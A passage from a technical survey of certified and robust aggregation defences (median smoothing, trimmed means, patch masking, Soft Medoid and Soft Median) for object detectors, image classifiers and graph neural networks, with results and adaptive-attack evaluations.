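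Small objects are harder to certify under this rule. Suppose the predicted box is exactly right and each edge has a certificate of ±7.2 pixels. For a square object, the worst case is that all four edges move inwards by 7.2 pixels. An object 100 pixels wide then has an intersection over union of about 0.73 and passes, while one 40 pixels wide has about 0.41 and fails.

The method takes the median of each coordinate separately, so the four edges of the final box can come from four different noisy copies of the image. Chiang and colleagues count it as an advantage that a percentile is always a value the base network produced. This holds for each edge, but the network may never have produced the box as a whole.

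### A bound from 2,000 samples

Nobody can compute the exact percentiles of a detector's output under noise, so Chiang and colleagues estimate them from 2,000 noisy copies of the image. They sort the 2,000 values of each coordinate and use the value at position $q$ as an upper bound on the true 92.5th percentile. This bound is too low only if at least $q$ of the values fall below that percentile. The number of values below it follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 1,850 and a standard deviation of about 12. They pick the smallest $q$ that gives 99.999% confidence, which is roughly 1,900. The lower bound is roughly the 100th value.

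Sampling therefore widens the interval from the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles to about the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample. For the example edge, this widens the certified range from ±7.2 to about ±8.2 pixels. Smoothed classifiers usually use far more samples. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives 100,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001 as standard practice.

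Even with 2,000 draws, each prediction takes 2,000 times as much computation as running the detector once. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still treats the computation needed for sampling as one of the main limitations of smoothing.

### Results on MS-COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 images from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, mainly with the YOLOv3 detector. They report average precision, which combines precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) over a range of confidence thresholds. Certified average precision is a lower bound on this score under any attack within the budget. All the smoothed detectors in the table sort boxes by location.

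| Detector and settings | Undefended | Smoothed, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, denoiser and both kinds of bin | 48.66% | 32.04% | 4.18% |
| YOLOv3, denoiser but no bins | 48.66% | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| YOLOv3, both kinds of bin but no denoiser | 48.66% | 9.49% | 0.44% |
| Mask R-CNN, denoiser and both kinds of bin | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN, denoiser and both kinds of bin | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

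The best smoothed detector loses about a third of its average precision on unattacked images, and its certified average precision is only about 4%. The denoiser matters more than any other component. The median is still robust to outliers without it, but the detector performs so badly on noisy images that there are few good predictions to take the median of. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN are more accurate than YOLOv3 when undefended, but their certified average precision is less than half of YOLOv3's.

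The certificate also covers only small perturbations. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values, so a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.36, spread evenly, changes each value by about a tenth of one brightness step. The noise has a standard deviation of 64 brightness steps per value. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 could reach an L2 length of about 30 on such an image, more than 80 times what the certificate covers.

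Chiang and colleagues varied the budget in a separate test on 500 images, keeping only boxes with an objectness of at least 0.8. Without an attack, the smoothed detector had 89.30% precision and 16.07% recall.

| L2 budget | Guaranteed recall | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13.5% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| 0.36 | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| 0.50 | 6.8% | 15.8% |

At a budget of 0.36, more than half of the original recall is still certified. Precision drops faster because its denominator is the largest number of boxes an attack might produce, which grows quickly with the budget. The low certified average precision therefore comes from both false boxes that the proof cannot rule out and real objects that an attacker might hide.

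### How much robustness does the certificate miss?

Chiang and colleagues also attacked their best smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation, which targets the part of a detector that assigns labels. The attack reduced recall by only 1.1%. They took this as a sign that the certificate is loose and that the true robustness is much higher.

The attack was too weak to support much of that conclusion. It took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, while the defender used 2,000. Five copies are too few to estimate a median's noisy gradient well. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Detection as Regression* (2020) had asked for an attack designed for this defence. An attacker who averaged many more gradients, or targeted the box coordinates near the middle of the sorted list, might do considerably more damage.

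The certificate guarantees an average precision of at least about 4% against any attack within the budget, subject to the stated confidence. The smoothed detector reaches 32% without an attack, and its performance against a strong adaptive attack within the budget could lie anywhere between these two figures.

### Trimmed means

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a trimmed mean instead of the median. It discards a fraction $\alpha$ of the noisy predictions at each end and averages the rest. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the mean, and the result approaches the median as $\alpha$ approaches one half. An earlier method, *RS-Reg*, used the plain mean, and its guarantee required bounded outputs.

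In α-smoothing the user first chooses which outputs are acceptable, for example any position within 5 metres of the right one. If the number of unacceptable predictions is no larger than the number discarded at each end, the trimmed mean is certain to be acceptable. That makes the guarantee a matter of counting. If each of $n$ predictions is acceptable with probability at least $q$, the trimmed mean is acceptable with probability at least

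$$\sum_{k=0}^{[\alpha n]} \binom{n}{k}(1-q)^k q^{\,n-k}$$

where $[\alpha n]$ is $\alpha n$ rounded to the nearest whole number. In Miri Rekavandi and colleagues' example, $n = 50$ and $q = 0.9$. Trimming 15% from each end gives a probability of 0.94, and trimming 20% gives 0.99. With no trimming it is $0.9^{50}$, about 0.005, because all 50 predictions then have to be acceptable.

The limit on vote shares then converts this into a perturbation budget. Suppose 98% of the noisy predictions are acceptable on the original input and $\sigma = 0.25$. An attacker needs an L2 perturbation of at least 0.19 to reduce that share to 90%, so for any smaller perturbation, the trimmed mean of 50 predictions remains acceptable with a probability of at least 0.99. This guarantee applies to the output a defender computes from 50 samples, whereas the percentile bound applies to the ideal median over all possible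 noise.

More trimming always strengthens this certificate, so the best choice for certification is close to the median, but trimming less improves accuracy. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues applied $\alpha = 0.35$ to a system that works out a camera's position from a photograph. In all three outdoor scenes they tested, smoothing lowered the certified median error at every perturbation size. However, their estimates of $q$ had only 75% confidence, whereas Chiang and colleagues required 99.999%.

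The choice among these aggregators can make no difference. In *FS-IQA*, Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025) compared them on networks that score image quality. With noise of 0.1, the scores from the mean, the trimmed mean and the median all had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human judgements, and with noise of 0.25 all three had 0.38. The researchers suggest that these networks produce few outliers under noise, which would leave the median little to correct.

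Adding a denoiser before the median raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.74. A denoiser built for the task, an approach that *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) introduced, raised them to 0.86 and 0.80. Shumitskaya and colleagues' own method, which adds the noise to the network's internal features instead of the image, reached 0.91 at both levels. However, its bound on image perturbations is not fully proven because it relies on a linear approximation of the network.

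### When the middle is the wrong answer

Noisy predictions sometimes form two reasonable groups. For example, a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes leads into the obstacle. Trimming the extremes does not help, because neither group is an outlier. If each prediction were a single number, the median would fall in the larger group, but the percentile interval in the running example includes values from both groups if the smaller one holds more than 7.5% of the predictions.

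Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, sort the predictions into clusters and take a trimmed mean within each. The system then picks one cluster at random, with probability proportional to its size. In 100 simulated drone flights without an adversary, the original controller crashed 36 times, the controller with ordinary α-smoothing 41 times and the one with clustered smoothing 10 times.

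In a driving test, the clustered method led to risky decisions in 2.5% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the plain mean and 16.5% for the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean did worse than the plain mean because it made the system underestimate the uncertainty about what the other driver would do. The certificate for the clustered method applies to each control output separately, so it does not guarantee a safe flight.

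### Certifying the mean after all

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, return to the mean and use more information about the noisy predictions. If their variance is at most $C$, a perturbation of length $R$ can move the mean by at most

$$\sqrt{C\left(e^{R^2/\sigma^2} - 1\right)}$$

For the box edge with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, this gives ±13 pixels, without assuming any limit on the range of the outputs. Zhang and Frank tighten the bound by also using the length of the mean's gradient. If the detector is linear near the image, the result is ±7.2 pixels, exactly the same as for the median.

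The median still has an advantage when there are outliers. If 1% of the noisy predictions shift 200 pixels to the right, the standard deviation rises from 5 to about 20, and the variance bound widens to ±54 pixels. The percentile interval stays within 8 pixels of the main group's centre.

On real networks, Zhang and Frank's method certified a larger average L2 radius than α-smoothing. The average was 0.210 compared with 0.120 for a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, and 2.152 compared with 0.817 for one that estimates age from a face, with a tolerance of 6 years. α-smoothing gave no certificate for 59 of the 100 faces, even with $\alpha = 0.49$, which makes it almost a median. Zhang and Frank did not compare their method with the percentile bound, which might have done better than α-smoothing.

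Their confidence intervals are also approximations that rely on a large sample. When they attacked 100 of the digit images with PGD, two of the certificates overstated the robustness, which is within the error rate they expected.

Most of this progress concerns networks that output a few numbers. For detection, *COMMIT* (2024) applies median smoothing to three-dimensional boxes from systems that combine several sensors, and computes a lower bound on their intersection over union. But Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, still describe certified defences for object detectors as at an early stage. Their own detector limits how much most of its layers can amplify a change in the input, but it has no certificate. On Pascal VOC, another standard set of photographs, adding this limit to adversarial training improved average precision by up to 15 points against attacks not used in training.

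## Adversarial patches: robust pooling of local image features

Median smoothing protects a detector against faint changes spread over a whole image. In a patch attack, the attacker instead changes only one small region but can set its pixels to any values. The attacker can print such a patch and stick it on a road sign. Defences usually assume that a white-box attacker can put the patch anywhere, even over the object, and that the defender knows only an upper limit on the patch's size.

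Adversarial patches are a promising case for robust aggregation because they leave most of the image clean. But the network must confine a patch's effect to the features near it, which most image networks don't do.

### Counting the features a patch can reach

An image classifier such as ResNet-50 computes a grid of local features and averages them before making its decision. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In ResNet-50 this field is 483 by 483 pixels, while the usual input is 224 by 224, so a patch anywhere in the image can influence every feature.

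In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of the ImageNet photographs. When they classified each local feature separately on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the share of wrong local predictions rose from 15.3% to 56.4% under attack. Some local predictions stayed correct because a feature depends most on the centre of its receptive field.

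Their defence uses BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 in which smaller filters shrink the receptive field. In the version called BagNet-17, each feature depends on 17 by 17 pixels, and neighbouring fields are 8 pixels apart, a distance known as the stride. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the field $r$ and the stride $s$, the patch can reach at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

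features along each axis. A 32-pixel square covers about 2% of the image and gives (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6. The attacker therefore controls at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 26 × 26 = 676 features, or about 5%. With a 33-pixel field, the number would be 64.

### From averaging to clipping

Average pooling lets those 36 features determine the result. Suppose the true class leads a wrong class by an average of 1 logit over the 640 clean features. The attacker can then win by giving the wrong class a lead of about 18 on each of the other 36, since 640/36 ≈ 17.8. Xiang and colleagues found that patches tend to create extremely large local logits for the wrong class. Similarly, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found that patches designed to work on many images usually produce feature vectors of very large norm.

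*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) limits how much each local feature can contribute. It replaces every local logit $u$ with $\tanh(0.05u - 1)$, which lies between −1 and 1. A logit of 20 becomes 0 and a logit of 100 becomes 0.999, so raising a logit from 100 to 1,000 gains the attacker almost nothing.

At worst, a corrupted feature gives the wrong class 1 and the true class −1, so $k$ corrupted features can subtract at most $2k$ from the lead that the clean features give the true class. If that lead exceeds $2k$, the prediction is certified. With 36 corrupted features, it must exceed 72. A clean feature with a logit of 20 for the true class and 0 for the wrong one adds 0.76 to the lead, so the defence would need at least 95 such features if the other clean features added nothing.

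Clipping can also remove useful evidence. Many small receptive fields show only sky or grass, so the few features that respond to the object need large logits to outweigh the rest. When Xiang and colleagues restricted the logits to between 0 and 5, BagNet-17's accuracy on ImageNette fell from 95.9% to 87.9%, while ResNet-50's fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Medians, votes and trimming

The same scarcity of useful features is a problem for the median. Suppose an object fills 200 of the 676 locations, and the true class has a logit of 10 there and 0 elsewhere, while a wrong class has 0 everywhere. The mean logit for the true class is 3.0, but the median is 0 for both classes, so they tie even without an attack. A trimmed mean that drops the 36 highest and 36 lowest values gives 2.7 for the true class. If an attacker makes 36 of the object's features hugely negative for the true class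 and hugely positive for the wrong one, the trimmed mean is 2.1 for the true class and 0 for the wrong one, so the true class still wins.

Xiang and colleagues suggested the median and the truncated mean as future work but did not test either for pooling. Researchers have tested majority votes, which are closely related to the median. De-randomized smoothing, an earlier defence, classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and counts the votes. Like Clipped BagNet, it needs a lead of more than $2k$.

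That rule does not account for the positions of the votes. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, 11 neighbouring predictions repeat the pattern right, right, wrong and end with two right ones, making eight right and three wrong. An attacker can corrupt any three in a row. The lead of five is less than the six the rule requires. But any three in a row already include a wrong prediction, so an attack can change at most two right ones, leaving at least six of the 11 right.

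Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, tested trimming in the network's first layer against attackers who change up to $k$ scattered input values. The layer multiplies each input by a weight, as usual, but drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest products before adding up the rest. For a simplified problem with two classes and Gaussian noise, they proved that a trimmed linear classifier with well-chosen weights tolerates nearly as many changes as any classifier could when the number of inputs is large. On standard image sets, adversarial training failed against these attacks by itself but worked well when combined with trimming.

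An older defence applies the median to the pixels themselves, replacing each one with the median of its neighbourhood. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an adaptive attack on such filters that spreads its changes over the image. The filter gave no protection on handwritten digits, where the attack succeeded on every image with an average distortion of 1.29, compared with 1.38 for the undefended network.

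### Robust masking

PatchGuard uses the fact that the corrupted features must lie together in one block. With BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, it works as follows.

1. Compute each feature's logit for every class and set negative values to zero.
2. For each class, slide a 6 by 6 window over the grid and find the position with the largest total.
3. Remove that window and add up the remaining values for the class.
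4. Return the class with the largest remaining total.

This resembles trimming. Setting negative values to zero limits how far an attacker can lower a class's score, and removing the strongest window limits how far they can raise it. Removing the 36 largest values, wherever they lie, would limit a wrong class's score equally well and would also work against several separate patches. But it would remove more evidence from the true class, so fewer images could be certified.

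To certify an image, the defender considers every place where the corrupted window could be. For a wrong class, let $t$ be the total outside that window and $e$ the amount the attacker puts inside it. The defence removes the window with the largest total, $e'$, so $e' \ge e$. What remains is

$$t + e - e' \le t$$

and the attacker cannot push the wrong class above its clean total outside the window. For the true class, the worst attack sets everything inside the window to zero, after which the defence also removes the strongest remaining window. If the true class still beats every wrong class's limit for all 21 × 21 = 441 window positions, no patch of that size can change the answer. In the example with 11 predictions, the true class keeps at least 4 and the wrong class at most 2, so masking certifies a case that the vote count cannot.

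### Accuracy with and without an attack

The table gives clean and certified accuracy for a 2% patch on ImageNet and a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10. BagCert, from *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021), also uses small receptive fields but trains the network directly for the certificate.

| Network or defence | ImageNet clean | ImageNet certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified |
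|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | none | 97.0% | none |
| BagNet-17, average pooling | 56.5% | none | 85.4% | none |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| PatchGuard with strips | 43.6% | 15.7% | 84.6% | 57.7% |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |

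About nine-tenths of PatchGuard's loss in clean accuracy comes from the small receptive fields. Moving from ResNet-50 to BagNet-17 lowers accuracy by 19.6 points on ImageNet and 11.6 on CIFAR-10, while replacing average pooling with robust masking lowers it by only another 1.9 and 1.5. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a similar loss from masking on ImageNet, between 1.2 and 2.4 points depending on the patch size, and a larger loss of 7 points from clipping.

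PatchGuard's advantage over Clipped BagNet comes partly from its aggregator and partly from how BagNet was trained. Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet with the strongest window of the true class removed, so that it learned to rely on evidence from several places. Without this training, PatchGuard's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 13.3% instead of 26.0%, so about two-thirds of the gain over Clipped BagNet's 7.1% depends on the training.

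With a smaller receptive field, the patch affects fewer features, but each feature contains less information. On CIFAR-10, reducing PatchGuard's receptive field from 33 to 9 pixels raised certified accuracy against a patch covering 6.2% of the image from 20.6% to 37.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.9% to 75.0%.

### Masking the image instead of the features

Later work avoided this trade-off by hiding parts of the image without changing the network's design. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) places 36 overlapping masks on the image, one at a time. For a 32-pixel patch, the masks are 64 pixels wide and spaced so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is.

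The members are now the predictions on the 36 masked copies. Possibly only one of them is free of the patch, so a median or a majority vote could easily fail. PatchCleanser tests whether a prediction stays the same under a further mask:

1. If all 36 predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each prediction that differs from the majority and classify its masked image again with each of the 36 masks added.
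3. If all of these new predictions agree with it, return that class.
4. If no minority prediction passes, return the majority class.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under all 666 distinct pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself. At least one mask hides the patch and gives the right answer, so the 36 predictions cannot all agree on a wrong class. A wrong minority prediction fails the test because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. If the majority is wrong, the correct prediction is in the minority, and it passes because its mask already hides the whole patch.

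With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, and 98.7% and 89.1% on CIFAR-10, for the patch sizes in the table. The undefended transformer's clean accuracy was 84.8% on ImageNet and 99.0% on CIFAR-10, so the defence lowers it by less than one point. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is higher than the clean accuracy of any defence in the table. However, it is much slower, taking about 672 milliseconds per image compared with 44 for PatchGuard.

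A transformer needs such protection as much as ResNet-50 does. It combines information from across the image through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. An attacker can therefore control both a feature's value and its weight. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes patches that draw the attention of the whole image to a single location. Patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy to as low as 0%. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) applies clipping to attention by capping individual weights.

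PatchCleanser's guarantee depends on the patch's size, shape and number. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each.

### Patch defences in 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet and 96.4% on CIFAR-10, a large improvement over PatchCleanser at the same patch sizes, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It uses a single round of smaller masks, arranged so that exactly six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree, the defence returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the majority class if no class does.

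This voting rule does not appear to justify the certificates. A mask that hides nearly all of the patch may also restore the correct class, which then appears seven times, so the rule no longer selects it. The many copies that still show the patch can then determine the result. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks cover the patch, not whether the vote recovers the correct class. The claimed speed is also doubtful. By the paper's formula, a 32-pixel patch requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666.

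PatchCleanser remained a baseline in late 2026, but its accuracy depends heavily on how the network is trained. According to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the original method certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images with two networks, because normally trained networks misclassified the masked signs. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

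Certification is easier if the system only has to raise an alarm. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), certified accuracy was within 0.5 to 5.8 points of clean accuracy on three image sets, with patches covering about 2% of the image. But an attacker can force an alarm every time and leave the system without an answer. *DetectorGuard* (2021) makes the same compromise to protect object detectors against patches that hide objects, and it lowers clean average precision by less than one point.

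Certified accuracy also describes a labelled test set, not an individual image that a deployed system receives. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this by certifying images that may already contain a patch. One of its measures is the share of successfully attacked images for which the defence recovers and certifies the correct class.

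## Graph neural networks: robust averages over a node's neighbours

A median should suit graph neural networks especially well. The attacker can add only a limited number of false edges, and each one adds a single neighbour to a node's average, so most of the values being aggregated stay clean as long as the node's real neighbours outnumber the false ones. This requires no change to the network's design, whereas image networks need smaller receptive fields to keep a patch from corrupting most of the values.

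### Message passing and false edges

The usual task is to label each node of a graph. In Cora ML, a standard citation network, the nodes are 2,485 papers joined by 5,069 links, and each paper's label is one of seven subject areas. About 80% of the links join papers in the same area, so a paper's neighbours are good evidence of its label.

A graph neural network uses this evidence through message passing. Each layer gives every node $v$ a new list of numbers, its embedding $h_v$:

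$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\mathrm{AGG}\left\{\left(A_{vu},\; h_u^{(l-1)}W^{(l)}\right) : u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}\right\}\right)$$

The members are the embeddings of the neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$ and of the node itself, each multiplied by a trained matrix $W$. $A_{vu}$ is the weight of the link, AGG is the aggregator and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The standard graph convolutional network (GCN) aggregates with a weighted sum, which behaves much like a mean. With two layers, a node also receives information from its neighbours' neighbours.

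The average paper in Cora ML has four links, so a GCN averages over five members, the paper itself and its four neighbours. False links add members without removing the real ones, so the clean members keep their majority until the attacker has added five. Five links are only about 0.1% of the links in Cora ML. For a paper with a single link, two false links are enough to match the two clean members. An attacker can also delete real links, but Geisler and colleagues found in 2020 that adding a few outliers does more damage than removing the same number of good neighbours. In one example they plotted, false neighbours making up about a quarter of the members pulled the GCN's average outside the region that the clean members span.

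### The Soft Medoid

A hard median or medoid is awkward to train inside a network, because only the selected member passes a gradient back. Other robust estimators were too slow to run at every node in every layer, or failed to filter out many of the false edges. Geisler and colleagues therefore smoothed the medoid. Their Soft Medoid is a weighted average, $\sum_i s_i x_i$, in which central members get more weight:

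$$s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_{q}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j - x_q\rVert\right)}$$

To compute a member's weight, the network adds up its distances to all the others, divides the sum by a temperature $T$, negates it and applies a softmax across the members. As $T$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the medoid. As $T$ grows without limit, the weights become equal and the weighted average becomes the mean.

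The next table applies this to five clean members with the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and adds a sixth.

| Added value | Mean | Soft Medoid, T = 1 | Soft Medoid, T = 10 | Soft Medoid, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 15.6 |
| 270 | 48.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 21.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,670 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

At the highest temperature, an added value of 100 or 270 distorts the result substantially, but a value of 10,000 barely distorts it. As the outlier moves further away, its weight falls faster than its value grows. This is why the Soft Medoid has the same breakdown point as the medoid, close to one half, for every finite $T$.

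Geisler and colleagues illustrate the proof with a simple case. Put $c$ clean members at zero and $m$ false ones together at distance $p$. Each false member is at distance $p$ from all the clean ones, so its distances add up to $cp$. Each clean member's distances add up to $mp$. The weight of a false member relative to a clean one is therefore

$$\frac{s_{\text{false}}}{s_{\text{clean}}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(c-m)\,p}{T}\right)$$

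If $c > m$, this ratio shrinks exponentially as $p$ grows, while the false value grows only in proportion to $p$. Their product tends to zero, so the attacker cannot push the average arbitrarily far. This holds at any temperature, though the temperature affects how large $p$ must be before the product starts to shrink.

The theorem shows only that the shift is finite, and Geisler and colleagues did not derive a limit on its size. In the table, a temperature of 1,000 satisfies the theorem but still lets one outlier move the result from 4 to 21. A moderate temperature can do better than the hard median, which would give 4.5 here, because it averages the clean members and gives the outlier almost no weight.

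In a graph, each member also has a link weight. The network multiplies $s_i$ by that weight and rescales the result, so the clean members need a majority of the total *weight*. The usual GCN weighting gives more weight to a link to a node with few links than to a well-connected one, so the attacker can gain weight by choosing false neighbours that have few links.

### Graph diffusion

The Soft Medoid is less effective at a node with only one or two neighbours, because it has few inputs to compare. Geisler and colleagues therefore combined it with graph diffusion, which replaces a node's direct links with weighted links to a larger neighbourhood. The weights come from personalised PageRank, which follows a random walk that jumps back to the starting node with probability 0.15 at each step. Nodes the walk visits more often get larger weights, and on Cora ML the network keeps only the 64 nodes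 with the largest weights.

Diffusion gives the aggregator more nodes to combine, but it does not remove the false neighbours, because the random walk follows false edges just as it follows real ones. Diffusion alone therefore adds little robustness.

Geisler and colleagues measured robustness with a version of randomized smoothing for graphs, which adds and deletes edges at random and takes a vote over the predictions. The table shows the average number of added edges per node that the resulting certificate covers on Cora ML, counting misclassified nodes as zero.

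| Network | Certified added edges per node | Clean accuracy without smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.21 | 82.3% |
| Diffusion, weighted sum | 0.20 | 83.5% |
| Diffusion, median of each coordinate | 0.32 | 80.1% |
| Diffusion, medoid | 0.51 | 72.4% |
| Diffusion, Soft Medoid with T = 1 | 0.52 | 82.3% |
| Diffusion, Soft Medoid with T = 0.2 | 0.66 | 77.0% |

The Soft Medoid with $T = 0.2$ triples the GCN's figure, and on Citeseer, another citation network, the figure rises from 0.11 to 0.60. The improvement is up to eightfold for nodes with few links. Softening the medoid is worthwhile, since $T = 1$ matches the hard medoid's certificate and is almost 10 points more accurate. The certificates are still small, as even the best network tolerates less than one added edge per node. Gaining robustness to false edges also made the networks less robust to changes in the nodes' own features.

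### The Soft Median

The Soft Medoid compares every pair of members, which becomes expensive for nodes with many neighbours. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, replaced it with the Soft Median. This first takes the median of each coordinate and then weights each member by its distance $c_i$ from that point:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-c_i / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-c_q / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}$$

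where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The cost now grows in proportion to the number of members, and the breakdown point is unchanged. The Soft Median also relies on diffusion or a similar PageRank step to supply enough members.

The first results looked strong. In one test on Cora ML, the attacker computed the attack on an ordinary GCN and could change a number of edges equal to 10% of the total. The GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 64.5%. The accuracy of the Soft Median network with diffusion fell only from 82.4% to 75.2%, close to the Soft Medoid's 76.1%. Diffusion with an ordinary weighted sum had 67.4% accuracy under attack, so most of the gain came from the aggregator.

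The Soft Median also worked on a graph of 111 million papers. When the attacker could change a number of links equal to a quarter of the target node's total, attacks on single nodes succeeded about 90% of the time against an undefended network and 30% against one with the Soft Median.

In the same study, however, a PGD attack on Cora ML moved the Soft Median's output after the first round of message passing only about 20% less than the GCN's. The false neighbours that attacks add in practice lie at moderate distances, where a high breakdown point guarantees little. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues warned that their defence could give a false sense of robustness, and that the breakdown point does not prove adversarial robustness.

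### Adaptive attacks on seven graph defences

Most evaluations of graph defences at the time used transfer attacks computed on an ordinary GCN. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) instead tested each defence with attacks designed for it. The team surveyed 49 defences, sorted them by type and chose seven before running any experiment. The Soft Median with diffusion represented robust aggregation, and three of its designers co-wrote the paper.

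They covered evasion attacks, which change the graph after training, and poisoning attacks, which change it before. Each could be global, aiming to lower accuracy over all test nodes, or local, targeting one node, which gave four settings. For each defence they plotted accuracy against the attack budget and measured the area under the curve. For global attacks they counted only the area above the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which classifies each node from its own features and ignores the graph. They used this cutoff because a defender whose graph network does worse than an MLP would do better to use the MLP.

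The adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with transfer attacks. Almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN with well-chosen settings. The worst was SVD-GCN, which simplifies the graph before using it. Its accuracy on Cora ML dropped below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the edges.

The Soft Median did better than most of the seven defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that it and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, kept some robustness in some settings, although less than earlier tests had suggested. (They write "Soft-Medoid-GCN" here, presumably meaning the Soft Median network, the only defence of this kind among the seven.) Part of the Soft Median's apparent robustness in those earlier tests had come from weak attacks.

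### Restoring the Soft Median's gradients

PGD must be adapted for graphs because an edge either exists or does not. The attacker assigns a probability to each possible edge change and follows the gradient of the loss with respect to these probabilities. After each step, they scale the probabilities back so that the expected number of changes stays within the budget. At the end, they sample many graphs from these probabilities and keep the most damaging one.

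The Soft Median blocks this procedure at the first step. To choose a false edge, the attacker needs gradients for edges that do not exist yet, but the Soft Median computes distances from the median only to a node's current neighbours. Other nodes therefore have no weight and no gradient, and PGD cannot distinguish harmful new neighbours from harmless ones. This is gradient masking, although its source differs from that in a hard median. The softmax passes gradients to all current neighbours, but not to candidate neighbours.

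Mujkanovic and colleagues repaired the attack in several steps.

1. For each node, compute the distance from the neighbourhood's median to *every* node in the graph. Each candidate then has a weight and a usable gradient.
2. Switch off the hard filter in the diffusion step, which discards all but the 64 strongest links.
3. Start PGD from a strong perturbation found for an ordinary GCN instead of from the clean graph.
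4. Test the resulting graph on the complete, unmodified defence.

The first two steps change the function that the attacker differentiates, so the gradient is only approximate. This is harmless as long as the final test uses the unmodified defence. The same principle applies when an attack on an image network substitutes a smooth backward pass.

The attacker also needs a suitable loss for global attacks. With the usual training loss, PGD can use much of its budget on nodes that the network already misclassifies. Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly used either the margin between class probabilities or the hyperbolic tangent of the logit margin. The hyperbolic tangent levels off for nodes far from the decision boundary, so the attack directs its budget to the nodes that are easiest to flip.

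The attacks that worked against the Soft Median differed from those that worked against a GCN. In local attacks, the false neighbours had features more similar to the target's, probably because the aggregator would otherwise have discounted them as outliers. Global attacks did not show this pattern. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that when the attacker changes many edges at once, the false neighbours shift what counts as an outlier. Attacks on the Soft Median also deleted more edges, which removed clean neighbours from the average.

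Even these results may be too favourable to the Soft Median. The most effective local attack on most of the other defences was a gradient-free brute-force search, which tries every possible change to one edge near the target, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not run it against the Soft Median because recomputing the PageRank weights for every candidate would have taken too long.

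### Why bounded shifts add up

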